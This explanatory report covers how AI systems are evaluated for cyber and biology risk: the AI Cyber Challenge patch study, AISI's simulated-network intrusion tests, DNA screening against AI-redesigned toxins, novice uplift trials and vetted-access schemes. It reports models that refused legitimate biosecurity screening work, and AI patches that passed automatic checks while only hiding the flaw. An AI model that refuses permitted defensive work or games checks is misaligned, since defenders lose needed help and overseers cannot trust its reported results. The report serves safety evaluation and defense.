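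To learn how hard the flaws were, Zhang and colleagues ran simpler tools on them under ideal conditions. Fuzzing, a technique much older than current AI models, triggered more than half of the planted flaws (34 of 63) without any language model. It triggered 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java.

Six of the seven systems triggered between seven and 16 flaws that fuzzing alone had missed, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to language models. The models were especially useful when a system had a recent code change to examine or had to construct an input in a complicated format that random variation would almost never produce. They did badly on flaws behind several steps of encryption, where small errors in reasoning accumulated.

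The rules required the finalists to release their systems as open source. Four did so on the day of the awards, and DARPA scheduled the other three releases for later that month. DARPA and ARPA-H, the government's health research agency, offered another $1.4 million in prizes for teams that built the technology into software used in critical infrastructure.

Criminals can download the systems too, and small defenders may struggle to use them. Zhang and colleagues point out that the systems were built to run on clusters of cloud machines with budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge, whereas a volunteer maintainer needs something cheap that runs on one computer. The OSS-CRS project has begun to adapt them.

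### Whether a passing patch removes the flaw

Proving that a patch has removed a flaw is much harder than proving that the flaw exists, which takes only one crashing input. Another input may still trigger the flaw, or the patch may stop the crash by breaking program behavior that the tests don't check.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens with two AI tools, Claude Code (Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent) and MultiRetrieval (a simple patching agent from Team Atlanta's system). They gave each tool a triggering input and a crash report for every planted flaw, and allowed it several attempts. Two security experts then read the patches that passed all the automatic checks.

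| Tool | Flaws with a patch that passed every automatic check | Flaws with a patch that the experts accepted | Passing patches that the experts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRetrieval | 57 of 63 (90%) | 31 of 63 (49%) | 46% |
| Claude Code | 53 of 63 (84%) | 33 of 63 (52%) | 38% |

Automatic checks alone would have made both tools look far better than they were, and would have ranked them in the wrong order.

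Many of the rejected patches hid a symptom. When a program was stuck in an endless loop, a tool might limit the number of repetitions but leave the cause in place. Other patches blocked the route the crashing input had taken but left the flaw reachable by another. A patch to an image library produced the wrong colours along edges, and one to systemd, which manages services on Linux computers, stopped the crash but introduced a memory leak.

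An incomplete patch can be worse for defenders than a late one, because the maintainer closes the report and stops looking while attackers can still study the published change.

The mistakes also matter for the earlier illustration, in which better search tools on both sides leave defenders less safe if they fix fewer than half of the flaws they find. A maintainer who trusted MultiRetrieval's automatic checks would think 90% of the flaws were fixed, but the true figure would be 49%, even if every user installed every patch immediately.

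The stronger finalists did better than these two tools. About 16% of Team Atlanta's submitted patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' were wrong. Systems with high accuracy tended to test each patch against several inputs that trigger the flaw, fuzz the patched program for a few minutes, or have a language model review the change. All of Shellphish's submitted patches were right, but Zhang and colleagues think this probably reflects strict filtering and the particular flaws it patched. Stricter filtering reduces the number of wrong patches but leaves more flaws for people to fix.

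Expert review costs more than generating the patches. Language-model fees for the whole experiment were about $120 for Claude Code and $222 for MultiRetrieval, while checking the results took one person a week for each tool. Newer models may make fewer mistakes than the 2025 models these tools used, but a maintainer can't tell how many fewer from automatic checks alone.

Human developers also publish incomplete patches. *CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark of AI agents on real flaws, exposed 18 such patches. A fair judgement of AI patches would compare their error rate with that of busy maintainers, which can't be calculated from the count of 18 alone.

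### Benchmarks for separate abilities

CyberGym contains 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects. An agent receives a short description of a flaw and the program's code, and must write a test that triggers the flaw. This is easier than searching without a hint, and resembles working from a public advisory. When CyberGym came out in June 2025, the best combination of agent and model succeeded about 20% of the time. The agents also found 34 zero-days.

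That 20% dates from mid-2025 and is a poor guide to the models of late 2026, which routinely pass much harder tests that earlier models failed. Researchers still use the benchmark, though. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training models for security work, relies on CyberGym for comparisons, but uses a sample of 200 cases during development because running all 1,507 each time takes too many resources. It tests the limits of its models with separate benchmarks for writing complete exploits.

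CyberGym provides a description of the flaw and doesn't require a patch. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) has 920 cases in which an agent must find a flaw, trigger it and repair it. The benchmark checks the repair with tests written by the program's developers, after confirming that those tests run the code around the flaw. This should catch more patches that break something, but it can't catch every patch that leaves another route to the flaw open, because the tests cover only the behaviour that the developers thought to check.

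*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) scores AI agents as both attackers and defenders on real systems and expresses the results in dollars. Dollar values give more weight to flaws that somebody would pay more to know about, while a plain success rate counts trivial and disastrous bugs equally. However, a flaw's price may still be a poor measure of the harm it could do.

Whether models score better at patching than at exploiting depends heavily on how the test is set up. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the teams triggered 54 planted flaws and patched 43, but a crash was enough to count as triggering a flaw, so the contest did not measure full exploitation. Results for Claude Code and MultiRetrieval appear to show the opposite, since their patches passed the automatic checks for 84% and 90% of the flaws, while fuzzing could trigger only 54%. But both had the triggering input to work from,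 and expert review cut their success to about half.

Exploits are also easier to grade than patches, because an exploit either gives the attacker access or doesn't, while a patch can pass its tests and still be wrong. Comparisons that use only automatic checks will therefore tend to overstate how well models patch. A better comparison would give one model the same flaws and the same information for both tasks, and have experts read its patches. The best evidence from the final, which used 2025 models, suggests that writing a patch that passes its tests is easier than finding the flaw, but that writing a correct patch may not be.

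### Attacks on a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses simulated computer networks called cyber ranges to test how far a model can carry an attack without help. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one range, The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

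In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit AISI had set on how much text it could process in each attempt, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

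AISI then tested a later version of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. With three successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one between three and six successes would still occur by chance more than a third of the time. The results on Cooling Tower are further evidence that the newer version was better, because the older one had never finished it.

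These tests soon became too easy for the models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time at even the longest of AISI's shorter tasks, each of which tests a narrow skill, so AISI could no longer use them to measure the limits of the models' abilities. AISI had already announced that it would build ranges with better defences.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that Zero Energy, the hardest of the new ranges, took five months to build, and that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. Security specialists helped AISI build the network and review its design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route to its goal, so the model had to find its own way to administrative control of a fictional company's research systems.

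AISI published the results on 1 December 2026 in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. This gap is much too large to attribute to luck, unlike the one between three and six out of ten.

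The newer model was also faster and cheaper. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes.

### What active defenders would change

Nobody tried to stop the attack in either The Last Ones or Zero Energy. Zero Energy ran automated protection on its computers, but no security team, human or AI, read the alerts or responded to them. In The Last Ones, a model faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm, so it could keep trying different things until something worked.

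Even a small chance of getting caught adds up over a long attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of the 32 steps carries a probability q that a defender notices and shuts the attacker out. The chance of getting through all of them unnoticed is (1 − q)^32. If a model would succeed in 60% of attempts with nobody watching, its chance of success with defenders present is

0.6 × (1 − q)^32.

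This gives 43% when q is 1%, 12% when q is 5% and 2% when q is 10%. The result from a range without defenders could therefore be roughly accurate for a company that ignores its alerts but far off for one with a good security team.

Some steps in a real attack are easier to detect than others, and the chances of detection at different steps are not independent. A model might also act more quietly if it had evidence that it was being monitored, though this would take longer. AISI's results don't show how well it would avoid detection.

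The defenders' speed also matters. A team that takes a full day to investigate an alert could still interrupt a typical GPT-6 Astra run, which lasts almost two days, but a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run would be over by then.

Testers can include detection without building a new range. AISI ran several frontier models against a staging copy of its own systems, with detection tools and defences identical to those on the live systems. Every model found something worth patching. A defender can learn about its own network from such a trial, including which of the attacker's actions set off an alarm, but the results are harder to compare with those from elsewhere.

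### People working with AI

The AI works alone in all of these tests, so they leave out most of what a security team would do with it, such as deciding which of a thousand alerts to investigate or working out how far an intruder has got. An AI system that makes many mistakes could still be very useful to an analyst who spots them quickly, but a more accurate one could do harm if analysts stopped checking its work.

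The AI Cyber Challenge included a small test of triage, in which the organisers sent the systems 13 automated warnings about possible flaws, eight genuine and five false. Zhang, Park and colleagues report that, among the systems that relied on a language model's judgement, one got ten right and another got nine. Team Atlanta's system, which looked for a crash that matched the warning, wrongly accepted two of the false ones. Thirteen warnings are far too few for a reliable error rate, and the systems had no analyst to consult when they were unsure.

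*When AI leaves the lab*, a UK government account of security teams trying frontier models, describes work closer to practice. The teams had experts check anything important. They got the best results when they divided the work into narrow tasks and used a model for each one, which also helped control false alarms. These lessons from experience don't show how much better the teams did than they would have with their usual tools.

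To measure that uplift, researchers could randomly give some analysts an AI system and leave others with their normal tools, then have both groups work through the same alerts or staged intrusion. They would need to record how many real attacks each group missed as well as how fast it worked, since analysts who accept a model's first answer would look efficient if only speed were measured. In the Zero Energy test, AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

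The government teams also found that the choice of model mattered less than how they used it, and that many frontier and near-frontier models scanned code about equally well. Trail of Bits' second place in the AI Cyber Challenge is consistent with this, since its system deliberately used mid-priced models on carefully divided tasks. In the Zero Energy results, by contrast, one model failed every time and its successors never failed. Access to the newest model may therefore matter much less to a maintainer scanning code than to someone testing, or attacking, a well-protected network. The two kinds of work haven't been tested in the same way, though, and better tools might have helped GPT-5.6 Sol.

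### From tests to real networks

Some features of Zero Energy made the attack easier than it would be on a real network, and others made it harder. The table groups the main ones by their effect. Most come from the caveats that Help Net Security lists, but the grouping is partly inference.

| Feature of the test | Likely effect on the models' success, compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| No team responded to alerts | Raises it |
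| AISI disabled the models' safeguards | Raises it, compared with what a user of the public versions could do |
| A setup error let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended | Raises it |
| AISI turned off a Windows protection that worked badly in the simulation | Raises it, where real networks use that protection |
| The network had no forgotten old systems | Lowers it, since many real networks have them |
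| No human guided the models, and they had limited budgets and simple tools | Lowers it |
| The network had no cloud services and no real users | Unclear |

No one can calculate how far these effects offset each other, so a 100% success rate in the range can't be converted into a success rate against companies. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*).

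But Haigh also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees. This is an expert's judgement, and tests on a simulated network can't measure that share. Estimating it would require knowing how many companies resemble Zero Energy, how many are less secure, and how many would notice an intruder in time.

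The patching tests leave out release and installation, because they stop once a patch has passed its checks or, at best, once an expert has read it. The AI Cyber Challenge also did not score programs that lacked the ready-made testing set-up that fuzzing needs, so it dropped five of its 53 challenges. A company with old, poorly tested code would have to build that set-up before it could expect similar results.

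AISI plans to isolate the next version of Zero Energy more strictly and to start the models from two positions, one outside the network and one inside it. This should test separately how well the models break in and how well they spread, which require different defences. A company can reduce break-ins by taking systems off the internet, but it needs monitoring and a quick response to catch an intruder already inside.

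## Controlled tests in biology: DNA screening and help for novices

AISI could let a model attack an entire simulated company because nobody gets hurt when the attack succeeds. Biologists can't safely run a comparable test, so they test one barrier or one skill at a time, on a computer or with harmless organisms, and then have to judge what the result implies about a real threat.

### How screening software recognises a dangerous order

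Synthesis screening software compares each DNA order with known genetic sequences. It flags the order if the closest match is a sequence of concern, which usually comes from a regulated pathogen or a toxin-producing organism. *Beyond sequence similarity* describes this method as a limited rule-out test because it can rule out only known threats and their close variants.

DNA screening can produce frequent false alarms. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a test of BLAST, the standard program for finding similar sequences, in which an average of 34% of the results wrongly pointed to a sequence of concern. AI could make missed threats more common.

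A protein's function depends largely on its folded shape, and quite different chains of amino acids can fold into similar shapes. Scientists use AI design tools to search for such alternatives and for entirely new proteins, usually for good reasons. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* mentions designed proteins that bind to influenza virus or to the virus that causes Covid-19. Proteins like these could become treatments, or capture a pathogen from a sample so that a test can detect it. But a redesigned toxin might still be toxic even if its sequence differs too much from the original for screening software to flag it.

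### Redesigned toxins before and after a software update

In 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann worked with protein designer David Baker to test DNA screening using AI-generated alternatives to ricin, a plant toxin. The Tech (2025) reports that they sent the alternatives to four DNA synthesis companies and that nearly all of the potentially harmful sequences passed screening.

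The researchers then roughly followed the practice of coordinated disclosure used for software flaws. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, they worked discreetly for ten months with people from across the industry and distributed an update for the screening software to suppliers worldwide before publishing.

*Science* published the full study in October 2025. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the team generated about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, including ricin, botulinum toxin and proteins that help viruses infect people. The screening tools flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants. Microsoft's *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) reports that thousands escaped detection. Detection rates varied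 considerably between tools, and one missed more than 75% of the potential toxins.

*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the paper by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports that after the update, the tools detected an average of 97% of the variants that computer measures rated as more likely to work like the original protein. The missing 3% is a share of those variants, not of all 76,000. Because the 97% is an average over several tools, a supplier that uses one of the weaker ones will miss more.

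Nobody knows how many of the missed variants would have been toxic, because the team did all the work on computers, and a predicted shape is imperfect evidence that a protein works. In a follow-up laboratory study, Wittmann and other researchers tested redesigned versions of harmless proteins. The results suggested that the design tools may not be able to change a protein enough to evade the updated software and still keep it working. That is reassuring about the tools in the study, but some toxins may behave differently from the harmless proteins, and design tools are improving.

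In a later study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested whether four updated tools could still recognise redesigned genes from short pieces. Two did so reliably without further changes, even when the pieces were shorter than the minimum length in the 2024 US screening framework. The third missed many dangerous pieces and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better.

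The four tools still scored between about 0.5 and 0.8 on the short pieces that US guidance expected tools to handle by October 2026. A score of 1 means that a tool labels every sequence correctly, and 0 means that it does no better than guessing. The test also somewhat favoured the tools, because the team used only redesigned genes that at least three of the four had already flagged when given the whole gene. It therefore shows how well the tools can still detect such genes when they see less of the sequence, but not how often they would catch a new design.

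All of these tools still depend on resemblance to known sequences. Wittmann and colleagues expect them to become less effective as AI gets better at designing working proteins that don't resemble natural ones. A tool that predicted what a sequence does could help, but none is ready for suppliers to use. It may also be impossible to predict the function of a very short sequence without other information about the order or the customer.

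For now, the update is a fairly good example of defenders getting ahead of attackers. A supplier that installs it improves its checks on every order it receives, whereas a fix for NGINX protects only the servers whose administrators install it. The researchers also found the weakness before anyone was known to have used it. James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience told a news briefing that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins, Science News reported.

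### Novices in a physical laboratory

Anyone who got dangerous DNA past a supplier would still have to work with it in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone.

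Between June and August 2025, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together model how a scientist produces a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Staff gave participants the goal of each task but no instructions for reaching it, and participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The language-model group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The people who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

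The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks.

| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Central tasks, rate assumed in planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Central tasks, forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Central tasks, actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, participants who attended regularly | 79.7% | 62.5% |

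The main result differs between the groups by only one person. The models did not give these novices the large advantage that the forecasters expected. Four of the 77 people succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 13% for the true success rate, well below the forecast of 27%.

The trial could easily have missed a smaller advantage. The central tasks were much harder than Hong and colleagues had expected, so there were too few successes to compare. They calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

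Several other results suggest that the language model helped somewhat. The language-model group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, though the gap in success rates was statistically significant only among people who attended regularly. The language-model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps Hong and colleagues tracked. Its members got further even when they didn't finish, and someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish with more time.

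Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model to use more of the data. They estimated that language models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The lower end would mean that language models reduced the success rate, and the upper end that they more than doubled it. The estimated probability of any benefit was about 86%. Hong and colleagues added this analysis after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

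A modest advantage on each task might add up to a bigger one across several tasks. If three tasks were independent and an AI model made success at each 1.4 times as likely, success at all three would be about 2.7 times as likely. But someone who is good at one task is probably good at the others too, so the advantages need not multiply. Hong and colleagues' model gives an estimate of 1.32 for the three central tasks together, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

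### What the null result leaves open

The result covers individuals with little experience who worked with mid-2025 models for eight weeks. By late 2026, those models were more than a year old. Hong and colleagues say that newer models trained specifically for biology make fewer mistakes in some areas where the participants' models failed, and they warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Someone with a biology degree might also get much more out of the same model.

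Other features of the trial made the work easier than a real attempt to produce a virus. The participants had a laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and they did simplified tasks separately rather than as one project. They also used models without the classifiers that public users normally face. Completing the tasks therefore doesn't show that a novice could have carried out a whole project alone.

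The trial measures what AI models add to search engines, textbooks and videos. Five people succeeded with only the internet, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

### Novices at a computer

Novices gained far more from language models in a study of computer-based biology problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people problems from eight sets, some with multiple-choice questions and others with long programming tasks. Ten had backgrounds such as English or philosophy and alternated between working with and without language models. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program, and each worked only with models or only without them. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

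Access to language models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a 4.16-fold improvement, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one). Accuracy itself rose roughly 3.4-fold. Both figures are much larger than the estimate from Hong's laboratory.

The novices with models did better than the control group on seven of the eight sets. On four sets, Zhang and colleagues could compare them with experts who had the internet but no language models, and the novices did better on three. In the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical questions about laboratory problems, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while the experts scored 22.2%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test the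 experts with the same models.

The exception was a long virology problem, on which the control group scored 58.2% and the language-model group 53.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The organisers had given all participants the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage, because participants no longer had to find the right source. If they are right, part of the uplift on the other tests came from finding information that was already public. The result is also hard to interpret because the instructions contained an omission and the models sometimes refused to help.

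Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. They take this as evidence that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use, but the evidence is weak because the 89.6% would include anyone who never asked anything that triggered a safeguard. The study shows that the safeguards did little to stop people answering these test questions, but not how they would respond to someone openly planning to cause harm.

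### Why success on a screen may not carry over to the bench

The two studies measured different things, so a large effect in one doesn't contradict a small effect in the other. A test question states the problem and usually contains all the information needed to solve it. In Hong's laboratory, participants had to notice that something was wrong before they could ask about it. When a batch of cells dies, a beginner may not know whether contamination, rough handling or the wrong ingredient killed it, and may describe the problem to the model too vaguely to get a useful answer.

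Physical skill also matters, because a person can read a perfect description of how to keep a sample sterile and still contaminate it. Videos show the movements, which may be why participants found YouTube so useful. Participants in the language-model group could have sent the models photographs of their work, but 40% never uploaded an image.

The models were also wrong fairly often, and novices have difficulty catching mistakes. In the DNA assembly task, the models frequently suggested incorrect sequences and materials. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but the two groups asked for the correct materials at similar rates. Fast but wrong advice does more harm in a laboratory, where it can waste a week, than in a multiple-choice test, where each question is separate.

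Novices also made poor use of good answers. In Zhang's study, language models alone often outscored the novices who used them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with access to models scored 25.3%. In Hong's trial, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less. A model's own score would therefore overstate what these beginners could do with it. The gap could shrink as people learn to use AI, or as developers build products that guide users through the work step by step.

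The computer study is better evidence about planning and finding information, and the laboratory trial is better evidence about carrying out a plan. A model that removed most of the difficulty of planning could still leave a novice unable to do the laboratory work. It could be more dangerous when used by someone who already has the practical skills, but neither trial included such people using AI.

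### Bacteriophages designed by AI

Trained researchers have used AI to design entire working bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and not people. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues used models from the Evo family, which learn patterns in DNA much as a language model learns patterns in text. They used ΦX174, a well-studied phage that infects *E. coli*, as a template.

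According to Science News' *AI generated its first working genome*, the models produced roughly 300 candidate genomes, and 16 yielded viruses that could infect *E. coli*. This success rate of about 5% is enough for a laboratory that can test hundreds of candidates, but it would be a greater obstacle for someone who could test only a few.

Doctors can use phages to treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure, but bacteria evolve resistance to phages too. Three strains of *E. coli* in the experiment were resistant to ΦX174, and a mixture of the AI-designed phages rapidly overcame the resistance in all three, according to the summary in Astrobiology (2026). If this worked in patients, doctors could respond to resistance with newly designed phages instead of searching nature for suitable ones. The experiment was on bacteria in a laboratory, so the phages' safety and effectiveness in people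 are still unknown.

A similar approach might one day produce viruses that infect humans. To reduce this risk, the team left viral pathogens out of the models' training data. This limits what these models can do, but other developers could still include such data when training their own. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* treats models that design whole genomes as a different kind of challenge from those that design single proteins, because genome-design models can produce systems of many parts that work together.

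The experiment doesn't show that AI can design a dangerous human virus. Biologists have studied ΦX174's tiny genome for decades, so the researchers could draw on a lot of knowledge about which changes it tolerates. They also had the expertise to build and test the phages. Designing phages with AI, like redesigning toxins, is mostly an ability for specialists, so we would learn little about who gains from it by running a trial with novices.

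### Few measurements of uplift for defenders

Hong's and Zhang's teams studied what novices might gain because they were worried about misuse, but most biological defenders are not novices. Hong and colleagues think trained researchers may benefit more, since they can ask precise questions and recognise wrong answers. Hong's team also cites demonstrations in which AI systems worked successfully with scientists. But neither trial gave language models to experts. Testing Zhang's experts a second time, with the models, would have given a rough idea of how much a vaccine team might gain.

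One study does test a defender's task, gathering information about a customer after software flags their order. The supplier has to find out whether the customer has a legitimate reason for the order, which takes much longer than checking the sequence. In *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate of £73 for the customer check on a flagged order, compared with £0.53 for the sequence check. They tested five language models on finding information such as where the customer works, whether the institution is under sanctions, and whether the customer has published related research.

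The test used profiles of 41 real researchers with simulated orders. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with access to specialised databases, was right about whether to raise a concern 90.2% of the time, and two human screeners were right 89.0% of the time. Including a person's review of the model's report, the AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and took 2.5 minutes per customer, compared with $14.04 and 15.6 minutes for the human screeners.

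The saving matters because dangerous orders are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one order in a million is malicious and the software wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. The supplier has to check about 10,000 innocent customers for every malicious one. Based on the study's figures, this would cost about $140,000 without AI and $12,000 with it. A supplier that finds $140,000 too high may loosen its screening or stop it, so cheaper checks could improve security even if they are no more accurate.

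The accuracy figures are less certain than the saving. With 41 profiles, Acelas and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 10 to 14 percentage points or more. Both human screeners were co-authors, and the lead author, who decided which answers were correct, knew whether each came from a person or an AI. All the profiles were of researchers with a public record, who are easier to check than a student or a new company, and none of these researchers was trying to deceive anyone. In a small additional test with a fabricated customer, all ten combinations of model and tools caught most of the warning signs, but eight mistook a fake institution for a real one.

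Acelas and colleagues compared reports written by AI with reports written by people. They didn't test uplift for screeners, meaning whether an employee who reads an AI report makes a better final decision about the order. None of these studies measured uplift for outbreak analysts or vaccine designers either.

This uneven evidence can mislead anyone judging the net benefit of releasing a model. There is an estimate, however uncertain, for novices in a laboratory, but no comparable one for defenders. An official who treats the missing number as zero will think that restricting the model does defenders no harm. A supporter of release may instead overestimate the benefit by assuming that a model which answers virology questions well will also speed up vaccines, although much of the delay comes from trials and manufacture.

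A few trials with defenders would help if they measured results that matter. Trials with outbreak analysts could measure how many days sooner a team recognises a simulated outbreak and how many false alarms it raises. Trials with vaccine designers could count how many of each group's candidates produce a good immune response in laboratory tests. Someone would still have to weigh days saved in ordinary outbreaks against a small change in the chance of a very harmful attack, and no trial can measure that change directly.

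Trials with defenders would also record how safeguards hinder their work. Acelas and colleagues had to leave out several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because they frequently refused the screening task on biosecurity grounds, even though the task was meant to stop dangerous orders.

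## Rules for sharing models and data with vetted defenders

DNA suppliers and security teams lose useful help when a model refuses legitimate work. A developer can avoid some of these refusals by loosening safeguards for people it has vetted. In *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, propose a method for deciding who gets access and how much. They wrote the method for cyber abilities, and the access programmes AI companies now run resemble it fairly closely.

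### How a developer decides who gets access

Ee and colleagues object that developers often decide on access by asking how attackers might misuse an ability, without asking which defenders could use it safely. They describe three approaches to granting access, with stricter ones for more dangerous abilities.

| Approach | Suitable abilities | Who gets them | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower-risk abilities, such as those that open models already have | Everyone, with extra help or early access for important defenders | Attackers can use them too, with little oversight |
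| Manage Access | Medium-risk and some higher-risk abilities | Verified defenders, in tiers | Vetting is slow and complicated, and favours organisations with more resources |
| Deny by Default | Abilities that could give a small group the power of a nation state | A few selected defenders, under close monitoring | Most defenders go without |

To choose an approach, the developer first measures what the model can do. Ee and colleagues suggest a scale from AISI that runs from 0, for no skill, to 6, for the skill of a well-resourced state. The highest score in any area determines how strict the developer should be, so a model that scores 2 at one kind of work and 5 at another counts as a 5. The developer should also consider what other people could build on top of the model, since extra tools and training can make it much more capable at little cost. Safeguards can lower the effective score.

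The next step is to set a specific goal, because a broad one like "fewer flaws in open-source software" leaves too many possible recipients. If the developer wants to catch flaws while people are still writing the code, the obvious recipients are open-source developers and the platforms they use. If it wants to fix flaws in existing programs, security researchers may be a better choice.

The developer then judges each candidate's criticality (how much others depend on it) and maturity (how securely and quickly it could adopt the model). Ee and colleagues put two groups first. "Keystone defenders", such as Apple and Microsoft, score high on both measures. "Low-maturity critical actors", such as many power and water companies, are just as critical but need help with security and adoption. Independent researchers and other capable but less critical defenders come second.

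In one example of Manage Access, keystone defenders get the full model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security firms and researchers can use the model to write a demonstration exploit, but not to get a detailed plan for attacking a particular target. Everyone else gets the model with its ordinary safeguards.

Even under Deny by Default, Ee and colleagues want some defenders to have the model. Attackers may steal it, build their own, or use an open-weight model that is only slightly behind. Refusing everyone may therefore not keep the ability from attackers, and defenders would then face it without having used it themselves. The few who get access should be those whose work protects others. Microsoft's software runs on more than 1.4 billion devices, so when Microsoft fixes a flaw early, it protects far more people than a bank does by fixing one in its own systems.

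A water company's security may be too weak for it to be trusted with a login to such a model. In one of the example schemes, the model's owner, perhaps a government, instead runs simulated attacks on other organisations and gives them the results. The water company can then learn where it is vulnerable without using the model itself.

A weakness of the scoring rule is that, taken literally, it would restrict a model that is excellent at sorting alerts but mediocre at writing exploits as tightly as one with the opposite skills. Ee and colleagues advise developers to match each ability to the defenders who need it, but this works only if the developer can offer one ability without the others.

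### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, its most capable model for cybersecurity at the time. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) justifies the program on the grounds that a defender's request can look just like an attacker's.

People who verified their identity faced fewer automated blocks. Researchers and teams who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only level. OpenAI also committed $10 million in model-usage credits to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

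Individuals verify their identity by submitting a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processes (Willison, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). Companies apply through their OpenAI account representative (SecureWorld, *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program*, 2026). Checking IDs makes it harder for people OpenAI bans to return and gives investigators a name to start from, but it doesn't show what someone intends to do.

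In April, OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added higher tiers with access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work. This model could also analyse compiled programs without their source code, which helps defenders because malware rarely comes with source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says that the company would first offer the model to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers because it was more permissive.

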